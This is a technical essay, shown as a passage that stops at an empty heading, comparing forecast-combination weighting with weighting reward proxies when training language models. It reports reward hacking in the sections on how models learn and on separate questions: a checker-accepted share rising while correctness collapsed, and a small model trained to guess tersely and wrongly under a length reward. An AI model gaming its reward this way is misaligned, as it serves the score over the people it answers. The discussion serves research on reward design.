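# Fitted weights over reward proxies and the forecast combination puzzle

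## Proxy objectives, weights and the forecasting result

Developers often train an AI system on several scores at once. The training method accepts one number per answer, so they multiply each score by a weight and add up the products. Forecasters face a similar choice of weights when they combine several forecasts of one quantity. For decades they have found that a plain average is hard to beat, even when they have past data for estimating better weights. This is evidence for using simple weights in training too, but training scores differ from forecasts in ways that limit how far the finding applies.

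A team training a language model to solve mathematics problems might want correct answers in a layout that a program can read, no longer than necessary. It could give each answer three scores of 1 or 0, for matching the answer key, following the layout and staying under a length limit. In *GDPO*, an NVIDIA study, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) train models on similar combinations, such as correctness and format for calling software tools, or accuracy and a length limit for mathematics.

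What the team wants in the end, an answer that serves the person who asked, is the *true objective*. Nobody can measure it cheaply or fully. A *proxy* is a measurable signal that the team uses in its place. All three marks are proxies, correctness included, since a right final number can follow from bad reasoning. A *weight* is the number that multiplies a proxy before the addition. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and $K$ proxies, the score is

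$$R(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + w_2 r_2(x,y) + \dots + w_K r_K(x,y)$$

where $r_k$ is the mark on proxy $k$ and $w_k$ its weight.

A code sample in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rescales each proxy, then weights correctness, format and length at 1.0, 0.3 and 0.1. The last column below shows the totals that the same weights give on raw marks of 0 and 1.

| Answer | Correct | Format | Brief | Plain average | Weights 1.0, 0.3, 0.1 |
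|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, well laid out, long | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| Right, badly laid out, long | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| Wrong, well laid out, brief | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.4 |

Under the plain average, the wrong answer scores the same as the better of the two right answers and higher than the other, but it scores lowest under the unequal weights.

*Equal weights* give every proxy the same multiplier, so the score is a plain average. *Fitted weights* are computed from data before training starts. For example, the team might show people pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, and compute the weights that make the weighted sum agree best with those choices. *Adaptive weights* change during training, depending on how the proxies are developing. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) describes two such methods. POW3R starts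 with weights that people have assigned and rescales them according to how much the model's current answers differ on each criterion, while DIVA weights each criterion by the variance of its scores. Many weights are just picked by hand, and 1.0, 0.3 and 0.1 look like an example. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes the combining step as an engineering choice that developers tune for each project, assuming that some setting will work.

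The meaning of equal weights also depends on the units of the rewards. In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling task, the correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so in a plain sum, correctness can change the total by up to six times as much as format. Their method rescales each reward before adding them. Forecasters rarely have this problem because all their forecasts of a quantity use the same unit.

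### How a model learns from the score

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring rule grades them, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers call the model a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly the procedure pushes the policy toward higher scores. A developer can also apply optimization pressure without training, by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

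GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, is a widely used method of this kind. For each prompt it draws a group of answers, subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}$$

Answers with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and the rest less likely. Because the totals are rescaled to give $A_i$, multiplying all the weights by the same number changes nothing, and a plain sum trains the model exactly as a plain average does. The rescaling also discards information. Liu and colleagues point out that in a group of two answers, totals of 0 and 1 give the same values as totals of 0 and 2, about −0.71 and 0.71. An answer that satisfies both proxies is then reinforced no more strongly than an answer that satisfies only one.

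When there is no answer key, developers often use a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a judge model checks an answer against one by one. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), every prompt has its own list of yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight. The paper compares a weighted sum of the verdicts with a single overall score from a judge that reads the whole list. With the overall score, the designer doesn't have to tune weights. When each prompt has its own rubric, the number of weights grows quickly. The training set-up in *Autorubric* (2026) uses 402 prompts with 7.44 criteria each on average, or about 3,000 criteria in all, and only answers to a criterion's own prompt give direct information about it.

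*Reward hacking* occurs when the optimized score rises while the true objective falls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a case of GRPO training with an automatic checker that makes mistakes. The share of answers that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%, and the directions were the same in all five repetitions. The reward in this case was not a weighted sum. A single flawed proxy is enough to cause reward hacking, so a failed training run does not by itself show that the weights are at fault.

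### The result from forecasting

People averaged estimates long before anyone had a theory of it. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace the idea at least to Francis Galton, who in 1906 found that the average of 787 guesses of an ox's weight came remarkably close to the real figure. The modern literature starts with Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*. They had two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers. The usual reaction, they observed, was to find out which forecast was better and throw the other away, although the discarded one nearly always held some useful independent information. They kept both:

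$$f_c = a f_1 + (1-a) f_2$$

and derived the weight $a$ from the past errors of the two forecasts. The combination could achieve a lower mean squared error than either forecast alone. The weights sum to one, so that two forecasts without systematic bias yield a combination without systematic bias. Reward weights come with no such constraint.

Twenty years later, Clemen (1989) reviewed more than 200 items in *Combining forecasts*. Combining helped almost everywhere, but he could not explain why refinements added so little. In many studies, the simple average of the forecasts was best or almost best. He asked why it worked so well and under what conditions other methods would do better.

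The name "forecast combination puzzle" came from Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*. They forecast output growth using quarterly data from 1959 to 1999 and up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from individual predictors were unstable over time and across countries. The most successful combinations, including the mean, were those that reacted least to each forecast's recent performance. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, and Chan and Pauwels (2015), in *Is it optimal to combine forecast with a simple average?*, both credit Stock and Watson with the name. Chan and Pauwels credit Clemen with raising the puzzle itself.

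The *forecast combination puzzle* is the repeated finding that simple averages of forecasts match or beat combinations with estimated optimal weights. This is puzzling because the estimated weights should do better given enough data. Forecasters sometimes call these weights "adaptive" because they respond to past errors. In reward design, they correspond to fitted weights if the team computes them once, and to adaptive weights only if it keeps recomputing them during training.

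### Two separate questions

Weights fitted to a finite sample differ from the weights that are best for the whole population, and this gap is called *estimation error*. Weights that overfit agree well with the preferences they were fitted to but predict new preferences badly, perhaps worse than a plain average would. The forecast combination puzzle concerns this same comparison between fitted weights and a plain average on new data. A team can check for overfitting without training a model by setting aside part of its preference data, fitting the weights on the rest, and counting how often each weighting picks the answer people preferred in the held-out part.

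The forecast combination puzzle does not show whether optimizing a weighted sum exploits errors in the weights. In forecasting, a bad weight only makes the combined forecast less accurate, because next quarter's output does not move towards the forecast. When the weighted sum is a reward, training shifts the policy towards answers that score highly on it, and these answers may have been rare in the data used to check the weights.

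A simplified version of a model that Li and colleagues analyse shows the mechanism. Suppose correctness matters nine times as much as brevity to the designer, so the true weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The policy can either reason at length, which gives a correct answer 90% of the time but never a brief one, or guess, which always gives a brief but wrong answer. Under the true weights, reasoning scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and guessing scores 0.1. Under equal weights of 0.5, reasoning scores 0.45 and guessing scores 0.5. Training on the equally weighted average therefore favours guessing, even though the proxies measure correctness and brevity perfectly.

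Li and colleagues saw the same thing in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight language model. They asked it for the remainder when 46 to the power 925 is divided by 21. After training on correctness alone, it wrote 205 tokens (word fragments) and correctly answered 4. After training on the sum of correctness and a reward for staying under 200 tokens, it wrote 8 tokens and answered 1.

Nobody had estimated those weights, so estimation error played no part. Equal weights can predict better than fitted ones and still give a policy something to exploit. A large preference sample may also yield precise weights for the answers a model gives today, but those weights may fail on the answers it gives after training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as overfitting to brittle estimates of the rubric. The description is apt, but it conflates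 estimation error with the problem of a policy that moves away from the data. More preference data reduces the first problem but does little about the second.

### Rival measures and components

Forecasts of one quantity are *rival measures*, or noisy readings of the same thing. Clemen and Winkler (1986) combined forecasts of gross national product from four major econometric models. All four models forecast the same figure, and one may overestimate it when another underestimates it, so averaging cancels part of the error.

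Correctness, format and brevity are *components*, meaning separate qualities that the designer wants. Brevity is not a noisy measure of correctness, so averaging the two does not cancel out errors. A gain in one component can also hide the lack of a gain in another. During the training run in *Autorubric*, the mean rubric score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over the first three passes through the data. Criteria on style, phrasing and format gained the most up to the version the researchers selected, while some criteria on content and fact remained unresolved.

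A weight on a rival measure expresses how reliable the measure is, whereas a weight on a component expresses how much the component is worth. Yazdani and colleagues make this distinction within a single rubric. The points on a criterion set how much it should count, while their method estimates how informative the verdict on that criterion is about the answer's overall quality. They treat criteria like questions in a school test, each with a difficulty and a power to separate good answers from poor ones, and then look for the level of quality that best explains the pattern of passes and failures. If every current answer satisfies a criterion that forbids dangerous medical advice, that criterion cannot be used to tell which answer is better, so its weight as a measure should be close to zero, even though its weight as a component should be high because avoiding such advice matters.

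Real rubrics seem to fall between the two. Yazdani and colleagues tried to predict an answer's verdict on one criterion from its verdicts on all the others. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the predictions reached 65.8 within a criterion. So the criteria share some common quality, but much of each verdict is specific to its criterion.

Some reward mixes combine competing measures of the same thing. A reward model is a network that learns from human preferences to predict how much people would like an answer, and developers sometimes train several for the same purpose and combine their scores. The forecasting result applies most directly to these ensembles, but their errors may not cancel. Li and colleagues cite evidence that the reward models in an ensemble share systematic errors, so combining them reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

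Weights on components can also overfit. Clemen credits the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth with a 1975 theoretical explanation of why equal weights generally perform well, and it covers cues as well as forecasts. Cues are the separate pieces of information an expert uses to form a judgment, such as the test results a clinician considers. Fitting reward weights to human preferences has the same form, because several different components are used to predict one recorded choice. The statistics of estimated weights therefore apply even when the components measure entirely different things.

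Reward weights are fitted to a less reliable target than forecast weights. A forecaster eventually learns the actual figure for national product, but a reward designer has only people's recorded choices, which are themselves a proxy for the true objective. Equal weights also make a stronger assumption in reward design. Giving four forecasts of national product equal weight implies only that nobody knows which model is best, whereas giving correctness and layout equal weight treats a tidy page as worth as much as a right answer.

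## Why estimated weights can do worse than equal ones

If a team knew how its proxies' errors behaved, it could compute weights at least as good as equal weights, because equal weights are one of its options. In practice it has to estimate the weights from a limited number of labelled cases. The estimated weights do worse than equal weights when estimation error reduces accuracy by more than the best weights would have improved it. A short calculation gives the size of both effects.

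### The error of a weighted sum

Suppose a team has $K$ proxies that all measure the same thing, such as several reward models that score how helpful an answer is. If the true value of the answer is $\theta$, proxy $k$ gives

$$r_k = \theta + e_k$$

where the error $e_k$ averages zero over many answers. The *covariance matrix* $S$ is a table of how the errors vary together. It has the variance of each error on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of errors elsewhere. When the weights sum to one, the weighted sum equals $\theta$ plus the weighted sum of the errors, so the variance of the combined error is

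$$w'Sw = \sum_j \sum_k w_j w_k S_{jk}$$

where $w$ is the column of weights and $w'$ is the same column written as a row. Under GRPO this restriction is harmless for any weights with a positive total, since their overall scale doesn't affect training.

At the minimum, shifting a tiny amount of weight from one proxy to another leaves the variance unchanged. This happens only if every entry of $Sw$ is the same number. The optimal weights are therefore proportional to the inverse of $S$ times a vector of ones, and dividing by their total makes them sum to one:

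$$w^* = \frac{S^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}'S^{-1}\mathbf{1}}, \qquad \text{with variance } \frac{1}{\mathbf{1}'S^{-1}\mathbf{1}}$$

This is Bates and Granger's solution for two forecasts, which Newbold and Granger extended to larger sets in 1974, as Wang and colleagues recount. With two proxies whose errors have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the optimal weight on the first is

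$$w_1^* = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Suppose reward model A has an error variance of 1, reward model B has an error variance of 1.5, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The covariance is 0.5 × √1.5 = 0.612. The optimal weight on A is then 0.888 / 1.275, or about 0.70, which leaves 0.30 for B. The combined error has a variance of 0.882 under these weights and 0.931 under equal weights. Equal weights therefore give 5.6% more variance than the optimal weights, and removing that excess is the most a team could gain by finding the perfect weights.

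Equal weights already provide most of the benefit of combining proxies. The squared error of a weighted average equals the weighted average of the individual squared errors, minus a term that grows with the disagreement among the proxies. Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, extends this old identity from squared error to a wide family of scoring rules. In the example, A and B have an average variance of 1.25. Their disagreement lowers this by 0.319 under equal weights, and switching to optimal weights lowers it by only another 0.049.

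### When equal weights are the best weights

Equal weights are exactly optimal when every row of $S$ has the same sum, because $S$ times a vector of equal weights then has equal entries. In the simplest case, all errors have the same variance and all pairs of errors have the same correlation. Krüger derives this case by assuming that all the forecasts perform equally well on average and that every pair differs by the same expected amount.

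Row sums can also be equal when the correlations differ. *Combining Forecasts – On Why Averaging Beats Optimal Linear Weights* (Elliott and Liao, 2025) gives an example with four forecasts of equal variance, where each forecast's error has one correlation with two of the others and a different correlation with the third. Equal weights are still optimal. With only two proxies, equal variances are enough to make equal weights optimal, whatever the correlation.

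If all errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the plain average has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(K-1)\rho}{K}$$

For a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.75 with two proxies and 0.625 with four, and it never falls below 0.5 however many proxies the team adds. All the proxies share the remaining error, so no choice of weights summing to one can remove it. Reward models trained on similar data may share error in this way, in which case no weighting would help much.

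Nobody expects real proxies to be exactly alike, but Krüger defends assuming equal performance as a sensible default when the track record is short, forecasters come and go, or their relative accuracy changes over time. A developer who has just trained three new reward models has hardly any record to go on.

### What estimation costs

To estimate the weights, the team needs labelled cases, meaning answers whose true value it knows, so that it can see how far off each proxy was. Wang and colleagues note that computing the optimal weights from such data amounts to an ordinary least-squares regression in which the weights must sum to one. With two proxies, the combined error is

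$$w e_A + (1-w)e_B = e_B - w(e_B - e_A)$$

so the best $w$ is the slope that best predicts B's error from the difference between the two errors. With $K$ proxies there are $K-1$ such differences and therefore $K-1$ slopes to estimate.

If the errors are Gaussian, meaning that they follow a bell curve, standard regression theory gives the price of estimating the slopes from $n$ independent cases. On new answers, the expected error variance is the optimal variance multiplied by

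$$1 + \frac{K-1}{n-K}$$

Elliott and Liao use the large-sample version, in which the extra term is $K-1$ divided by $n$.

In the example, equal weights have 1/18 (the 5.6% above) more variance than the optimal weights. Fitting two weights on n labelled cases gives 1/(n − 2) more variance than the optimal weights, so fitted and equal weights perform equally well at 20 cases, and fitted weights do better only with more. With nine proxies and the same 1/18 gap between equal and optimal weights, the increase from fitting is 8/(n − 9), and the break-even point rises to 153 cases.

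| Labelled cases | Extra variance from fitting 2 weights | Extra variance from fitting 9 weights | Extra variance from equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.5% | 800% | 5.6% |
| 20 | 5.6% | 73% | 5.6% |
| 50 | 2.1% | 20% | 5.6% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 8.8% | 5.6% |
| 153 | 0.7% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 1.6% | 5.6% |

The tie at 20 cases has a simple explanation. If the team puts weight $w$ on A, the variance is

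$$0.882 + 1.275\,(w - 0.696)^2$$

so the penalty depends on the squared distance from the optimal weight. Equal weights miss the optimum by 0.196 every time. At 20 labelled cases, the estimated weight has a standard deviation of 0.196 around the optimum, so it misses by the same amount on average (in the squared sense). With fewer cases, the fixed miss is smaller than the typical random one.

These figures are optimistic for reward design, because a team rarely knows the true value of an answer. If each label has random noise with a variance of 1, the gain from perfect weights is still 0.049, but the regression's residual variance rises from 0.882 to 1.882. The number of cases at which fitted and equal weights tie then rises from 20 to about 40 for two proxies, and from 153 to about 316 for nine. Elliott and Liao's model has the same term, which represents the part of an economic outcome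 that no forecaster could have predicted.

Components don't fit the equation $r_k = \theta + e_k$, but if a team regresses an overall judgment of the answer on the component scores, estimating the weights adds variance in the same way. Without the requirement that the weights sum to one, the extra term is $K/(n-K-1)$. A prompt might have a rubric of seven criteria that apply to no other prompt. If perfect weights would again avoid 5.6% of extra variance, the team would need more than 134 labelled answers to that prompt before fitted weights did better than equal ones. If the labels were choices between pairs of answers, the team would need more of them, because such choices carry less information than numerical labels.

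### Negative weights

The formula for two proxies gives the noisier one a negative weight when the correlation exceeds the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger. For A and B, this threshold is 1/√1.5, or about 0.82. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, state the same condition for a pair of correlated forecasts within a larger set whose other errors are uncorrelated.

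At a correlation of 0.9, the optimal weights are 1.35 on A and −0.35 on B. B gets a negative weight, even though it is a helpful measure, because its errors largely follow A's but are larger. When A scores an answer 1 point too high, B scores it 1.1 points too high on average. So when B scores an answer higher than A does, that suggests both scores are too high, and subtracting some of B corrects for it.

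The correction is hard to estimate and lowers the variance only slightly, from 1 with A alone to 0.965. A team that dropped B would do better than one that estimated both weights from fewer than 30 labelled cases. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, conclude that when forecasters combine highly correlated forecasts of similar variance, negative weights emerge and the estimated weights vary widely. In the example, the standard deviation of the estimated weight at 20 cases rises from 0.20 when the correlation is 0.5 to 0.43 when it is 0.9. Radchenko and colleagues find that the usual practice of setting negative weights to zero has merits but is not optimal.

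A reward designer has another reason to avoid negative weights, since training with a negative weight on B would push the policy towards answers that B rates as unhelpful.

### Explanations of the forecast combination puzzle

Smith and Wallis (2009) argue in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* that finite-sample error in the estimated weights cancels the advantage that optimal weights have in theory. They support this explanation with a small simulation, a re-examination of an earlier study by Stock and Watson, and a large-sample approximation for how much the estimated weight varies.

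They also supported the popular advice to ignore the covariances and weight each forecast by the inverse of its error variance. For A and B, this gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and a variance of 0.894, about three quarters of the possible gain, without having to estimate the correlation. The advice is riskier when the errors are highly correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, the same weights give 17% more variance than the optimal ones. Claeskens and colleagues give an upper limit on this excess variance that holds for any error variances. For two forecasts, the limit is a third of the optimal variance at a correlation of 0.5 and more than four times the optimal variance at 0.9.

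In the Stock and Watson example, Smith and Wallis judged the simple average's advantage too small to have any practical significance. The usual tests might also fail to detect a real advantage for either method when the differences are this small.

Claeskens and colleagues object to the order of the usual derivation, which finds the optimal weights as if they were fixed numbers and puts estimates in their place afterwards. They treat the weights as random from the start. For two unbiased forecasts $y_1$ and $y_2$ of a quantity $\mu$, with a random weight $w$ on the first, the expected value of the combination is

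$$\mu + \mathrm{cov}(w,\; y_1 - y_2)$$

If the weight on the first forecast tends to be high when that forecast is above the other, the combination is too high on average, even though neither forecast is biased. The variance also changes. If the weight is independent of the forecasts, the combination is unbiased and its variance rises by $\mathrm{var}(w)\,\mathrm{var}(y_1-y_2)$, the same penalty as in the example of A and B. In general, random weights can also shift the optimum away from the textbook weights.

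Their simulation suggests that the extra variance matters much more than the bias. They generated series of 30 observations, estimated the weight on one of two forecasts from each series, and repeated this a million times for each setting. The bias was negligible in every setting. When the two forecasts were equally accurate, the estimated optimal weights raised the error variance by about 3% to 4% over equal weights. The Gaussian formula gives an increase of 3.8% for weights estimated from 28 pairs of past errors, the number used here. When the two forecasts differed a lot in accuracy, estimated weights did better than equal ones. In the most unequal setting, the variance was 2.71 with equal weights, 2.32 with weights that ignored the correlation and 2.28 with the full optimal weights.

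Judging by these results, the theory behind the bias is correct, but the bias explains little of the puzzle. It could matter more in reward design if a team trained its reward models and fitted their weights on the same preference data, because the weights and the scores would then depend on the same sampling noise. Fitting the weights on labels not used to train the reward models should remove most of this dependence.

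The two accounts differ on whether more data would solve the problem. The term "finite-sample error" suggests that it would, but Claeskens and colleagues doubt that this is easy to justify, because it isn't clear which quantity should grow. The Gaussian formula supports both positions. With a fixed number of proxies, the extra error from estimating the weights disappears as labelled cases accumulate, but it persists if a team adds proxies as fast as it adds labels.

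### How much there is to gain

Estimation error only partly explains why estimated weights can do worse than equal ones, because estimating a few regression coefficients is routine and usually works well. If optimal weights offered a large improvement, forecasters would see it despite the error. Elliott and Liao therefore ask how large the improvement can be.

Elliott and Liao start from forecasts of real GDP from 1968 to 2019 in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of economists in the United States. Among pairs of forecasters who had covered at least 40 of the same periods, the errors were always positively correlated, mostly strongly, and had similar variances. Based on these features, they consider only covariance matrices with equal variances, no negative correlations and no negative optimal weights.

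For most matrices drawn at random under these restrictions, equal weights increased the error by less than 5%. With seven forecasts and 100 past periods, the error added by estimating the weights exceeded the possible gain in nearly every draw, and with 200 periods it did so in about 90% of draws. Using more forecasts increased the error added by estimation but hardly changed the gains.

They also worked out which covariance matrix is worst for the plain average. In that case, one group of forecasts has uncorrelated errors, and a second group consists of near-copies of each other, each partly correlated with every forecast in the first group. The optimal weights are zero for the near-copies and equal for the rest. So even when the gain from better weights is large, the best weighting under these restrictions is a plain average over fewer forecasts. To choose which forecasts to drop, Elliott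 and Liao propose searching all the subsets for the one whose average had the smallest past error.

The table shows the mean squared errors from their simulations with seven forecasts and 100 periods for estimation. "Shrinkage" is a compromise between estimated and equal weights.

| Simulated forecasts | Optimal weights if known | Estimated weights | Plain average | Average of best subset | Shrinkage |
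|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two worth keeping, five near-copies | 1.500 | 1.596 | 1.715 | 1.528 | 1.689 |
| Six worth keeping, one to drop | 1.167 | 1.242 | 1.183 | 1.232 | 1.181 |
| Random correlations, no negative optimal weights | 1.404 | 1.495 | 1.427 | 1.464 | 1.426 |
| Random correlations, negative optimal weights allowed | 1.313 | 1.398 | 1.469 | 1.465 | 1.464 |

The plain average beats the estimated weights in the two middle rows and loses in the other two. The argument depends on its restrictions, because allowing negative optimal weights in the last row is enough to reverse the result. Elliott and Liao accept this and add that gains can also be large when one forecaster is much better than the others.

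That exception matters for rewards because a reward mix may combine an accurate answer checker with a crude word count, whereas professional forecasters read the same statistics and use similar methods. Equal variances are a reasonable assumption for several reward models of the same size trained on similar preferences, but a poor one for such a mix. Rubrics can also contain near-copies. If one criterion rewards concise answers and another penalizes needless length, equal weights count brevity twice.

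### Causes that more data would not remove

Qian and colleagues accept that estimation error is an important source of the puzzle but argue that forecasters often also choose the wrong goal. The right goal is to match the best single forecast when it is already about as good as any combination could be, and to find the combination that beats them all when each forecast contains part of the information.

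One of their simulations combines a forecast from the correct model with one that only predicts the historical average. If the predictable part of the outcome varies as much as the noise, a plain average of the two has 25% more error than the good forecast alone. In another simulation, the outcome depends on the sum of two variables, and each forecast uses one of them. Equal weights are then the best of all weights that sum to one. A regression without that restriction does better when the signal is strong, because it can give each forecast a weight of one and add them instead of averaging them. When the signal is weak, estimation error makes the regression less accurate than the plain average. Reward components resemble this second simulation, though under GRPO the restriction does no harm.

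Trying to find the best weighted average also adds more error than trying to match the best single forecast. Qian and colleagues cite results by Yang (2004) on the smallest unavoidable error that each goal adds. For $K$ forecasts and a large number of periods $T$, this error is on the order of $K\log(1+T/K)/T$ for the best weighted average and $\log(K)/T$ for the best single forecast. With nine forecasts and 200 periods, the expressions are about 0.14 and 0.011, although each leaves out an unknown constant.

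Weighting formulas can also be unsuitable for the data, because most assume that future errors will behave like past ones. Qian and colleagues simulated a series whose dynamics changed twice in 150 periods and tried three ways of estimating weights. With the whole history, all three did worse than the plain average, by 0.5% to 4.7%. With only the latest 20 periods, a method that ignores correlations beat the average by 2%, and AFTER, which aims to match the best single forecast, beat it by about 5%. Full regression had 64% more error than the average, since 20 periods were far too few for it. A longer history would not have helped, because the older data was misleading and recent data was scarce.

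Screening is another cause. Forecasters usually discard poor models before they combine the rest, and the best weights for those that remain are roughly equal. In a simulation with 20 candidate variables, only seven of which mattered, AFTER had 5.5% less error than the plain average when the researchers kept the best 80% of the models, but only 0.2% less when they kept the best 10%. So the average does well partly because of the screening. By the same reasoning, equal weights should work better for a short rubric pruned by experts than for a long list of unchecked criteria.

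Qian and colleagues doubt that the plain average deserves its reputation for robustness. When they added a useless forecast or an exact copy of an existing one, the plain average's error rose, while AFTER's hardly changed. They also suspect some publication bias, because researchers tend not to emphasize the plain average when it does badly.

### Shrinkage toward equal weights

Forecasters don't have to choose between the two extremes. *Shrinkage* pulls each estimated weight $\hat w_k$ part of the way toward the equal weight $1/K$:

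$$w_k = \lambda\,\frac{1}{K} + (1-\lambda)\,\hat w_k$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the team uses its estimates as they are, and at $\lambda = 1$ it ignores them. Equal weights miss the optimum by the same amount every time, while estimated weights scatter around it. A mixture has less of each fault. With two proxies, the best setting is

$$\lambda = \frac{v}{v+d^2}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the estimated weight and $d$ is the distance between the optimal weight and one half. For reward models A and B at a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 18/(n + 16).

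| Labelled cases | Variance, estimated weights | Variance, equal weights | Best λ | Variance, shrunken weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.992 | 0.931 | 0.69 | 0.916 |
| 20 | 0.931 | 0.931 | 0.50 | 0.907 |
| 50 | 0.901 | 0.931 | 0.27 | 0.896 |
| 100 | 0.891 | 0.931 | 0.16 | 0.890 |

Shrinking the estimated weights toward equal ones helps most around the break-even point. At 20 labelled cases, where estimated and equal weights perform equally well, averaging the two sets of weights achieves half of the possible gain. At 100 cases, averaging them makes almost no difference.

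Choosing $\lambda$ is hard because the best value depends on how far the optimal weights are from equal, which the team doesn't know. In Elliott and Liao's simulations, shrinkage stayed close to the plain average in all four designs, which was fine where the average did well. But when five of the seven forecasts were near-copies, shrinkage had an error of 1.689, against 1.596 for the unshrunken estimates and 1.528 for the average of the best subset. Shrinking toward equal weights works poorly when some of the proxies should have no weight.

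Wang and colleagues describe several ways of setting the amount of shrinkage. Clemen and Winkler blended a prior guess at the covariance matrix with the sample estimate. The guess counted as a chosen number of extra periods of data, so it lost influence as real data came in. Diebold and Pauly (1990) applied the same Bayesian idea to the weights themselves, moving them from their prior values toward the regression estimates. Diebold and Shin (2019) set some weights to zero and then shrank the others toward equality, which deals with the near-copies as well as the noise.

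Qian and colleagues reach a similar compromise by combining forecasts in three ways, with the plain average, a regression and AFTER, and then applying AFTER again to choose among the three by their record. In theory, the result has at most slightly more error than the best of the three, and its excess over the plain average shrinks in proportion to 1/T. In their simulations, it followed the regression when the signal was strong and the plain average when the signal was weak. A team fitting reward weights could take the same precaution by including equal weights among the settings it compares on held-out preferences.

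## What comparisons on real forecasts found

If estimation error explains the forecast combination puzzle, equal weights should do best when the record is short and the forecasters are alike, and fitted weights when the record is long or some forecasters are much better than others. Researchers can test this on real forecasts from people or models. They fit weights on the forecasts up to some date, combine the next forecasts with those weights, score the result against the outcome, then move the date forward and repeat. They evaluate the plain average the same way, but without fitting.

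### Economic forecasts with short records

In their study of output growth, Stock and Watson had at most 164 quarters of data per country and up to 73 predictors, each of which could supply a forecast. This was too little data to estimate a full set of optimal weights accurately. By the Gaussian formula, estimating 73 weights from all 164 quarters would raise the error variance 79% above the minimum. A forecaster at the end of 1979, with only 84 quarters of data, would have had more than seven times the minimum variance.

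On average, the individual forecasts did worse than an autoregressive benchmark, which predicts growth only from its own past values, yet combinations of them often beat that benchmark. Stock and Watson found the success of the simplest combinations hard to explain in a stationary environment, where statistical behaviour stays the same over time. A short record may therefore be only part of the reason fitted weights do poorly. If the best predictor of the 1960s was a bad one in the 1980s, weights fitted to the 1960s would have failed in the 1980s even if they had been estimated precisely.

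The European Central Bank has surveyed professional forecasters every quarter since 1999, asking experts at European institutions about growth, inflation and unemployment. In *Combining expert forecasts* (2013), Genre, Kenny and colleagues tried to beat the plain average of the answers using trimmed means (which drop extreme forecasts), principal components (which extract what the forecasts have in common), weights based on past performance, least-squares weights and Bayesian shrinkage. Only a few of these schemes did better than the average for growth and unemployment, but the evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation.

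When many schemes are tried, some will look good by luck. Suppose 20 schemes are no better than the average, but each has a 5% chance of passing a test anyway. If the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one scheme will pass. Genre and colleagues corrected for this with White's reality check, which tests whether the best scheme did better than the best of that many schemes would do by chance. They also warned against assuming that the improvements would last.

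The same four economists had been more confident three years earlier. In the working-paper version, *Combining the forecasts in the ECB survey of professional forecasters* (Kenny, Genre and colleagues, 2010), they thought the gain for inflation was significant even after correcting for the number of schemes. The survey had completed at most 48 rounds by then, and with so few observations it isn't surprising that their conclusion changed.

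A short record also makes it hard to tell which forecasters deserve more weight. Meyler (2020), in *Forecast performance in the ECB SPF*, notes that differences in accuracy among the survey's respondents sometimes look substantial. But a respondent's score also depends on which shocks hit the economy and which rounds they answered. A forecaster who skipped the rounds during a financial crisis will look better than one who answered every time.

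Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone (2012), in *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, were more optimistic about fitted weights in the same survey. They fitted weights for growth and inflation by least squares, requiring that no weight be negative and that the weights sum to one. These restrictions exclude the large offsetting weights that make unrestricted estimates erratic, such as the 1.35 and −0.35 that the formula gave for two highly correlated reward models. Many of the fitted weights are exactly zero, so the method also selects forecasters. It can be used even when there are more forecasters than past rounds, in which case ordinary least squares has no unique solution.

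Conflitti and colleagues report that the strategy performs well out of sample and is viable for large numbers of forecasts. This is a weaker claim than saying it always beats the average, but it suggests that optimal weights have a bad reputation partly because they have been estimated without restrictions.

Short records cannot explain every success of the simple average. Clements and Vasnev (2021), in *Forecast combination puzzle in the HAR model*, studied the volatility of a stock index, which forecasters commonly predict from its level over the past day, week and month. A simple average of the three predictors beat weights fitted by least squares. With 1,000 days of data, fitting three weights should add only about 0.3% to the error variance, so estimation error, the usual explanation, is probably too small to explain much of the result. But volatility tends to jump and subside, and weights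 fitted in a calm period may work badly in a turbulent one.

### Trained weights in the COVID-19 pandemic

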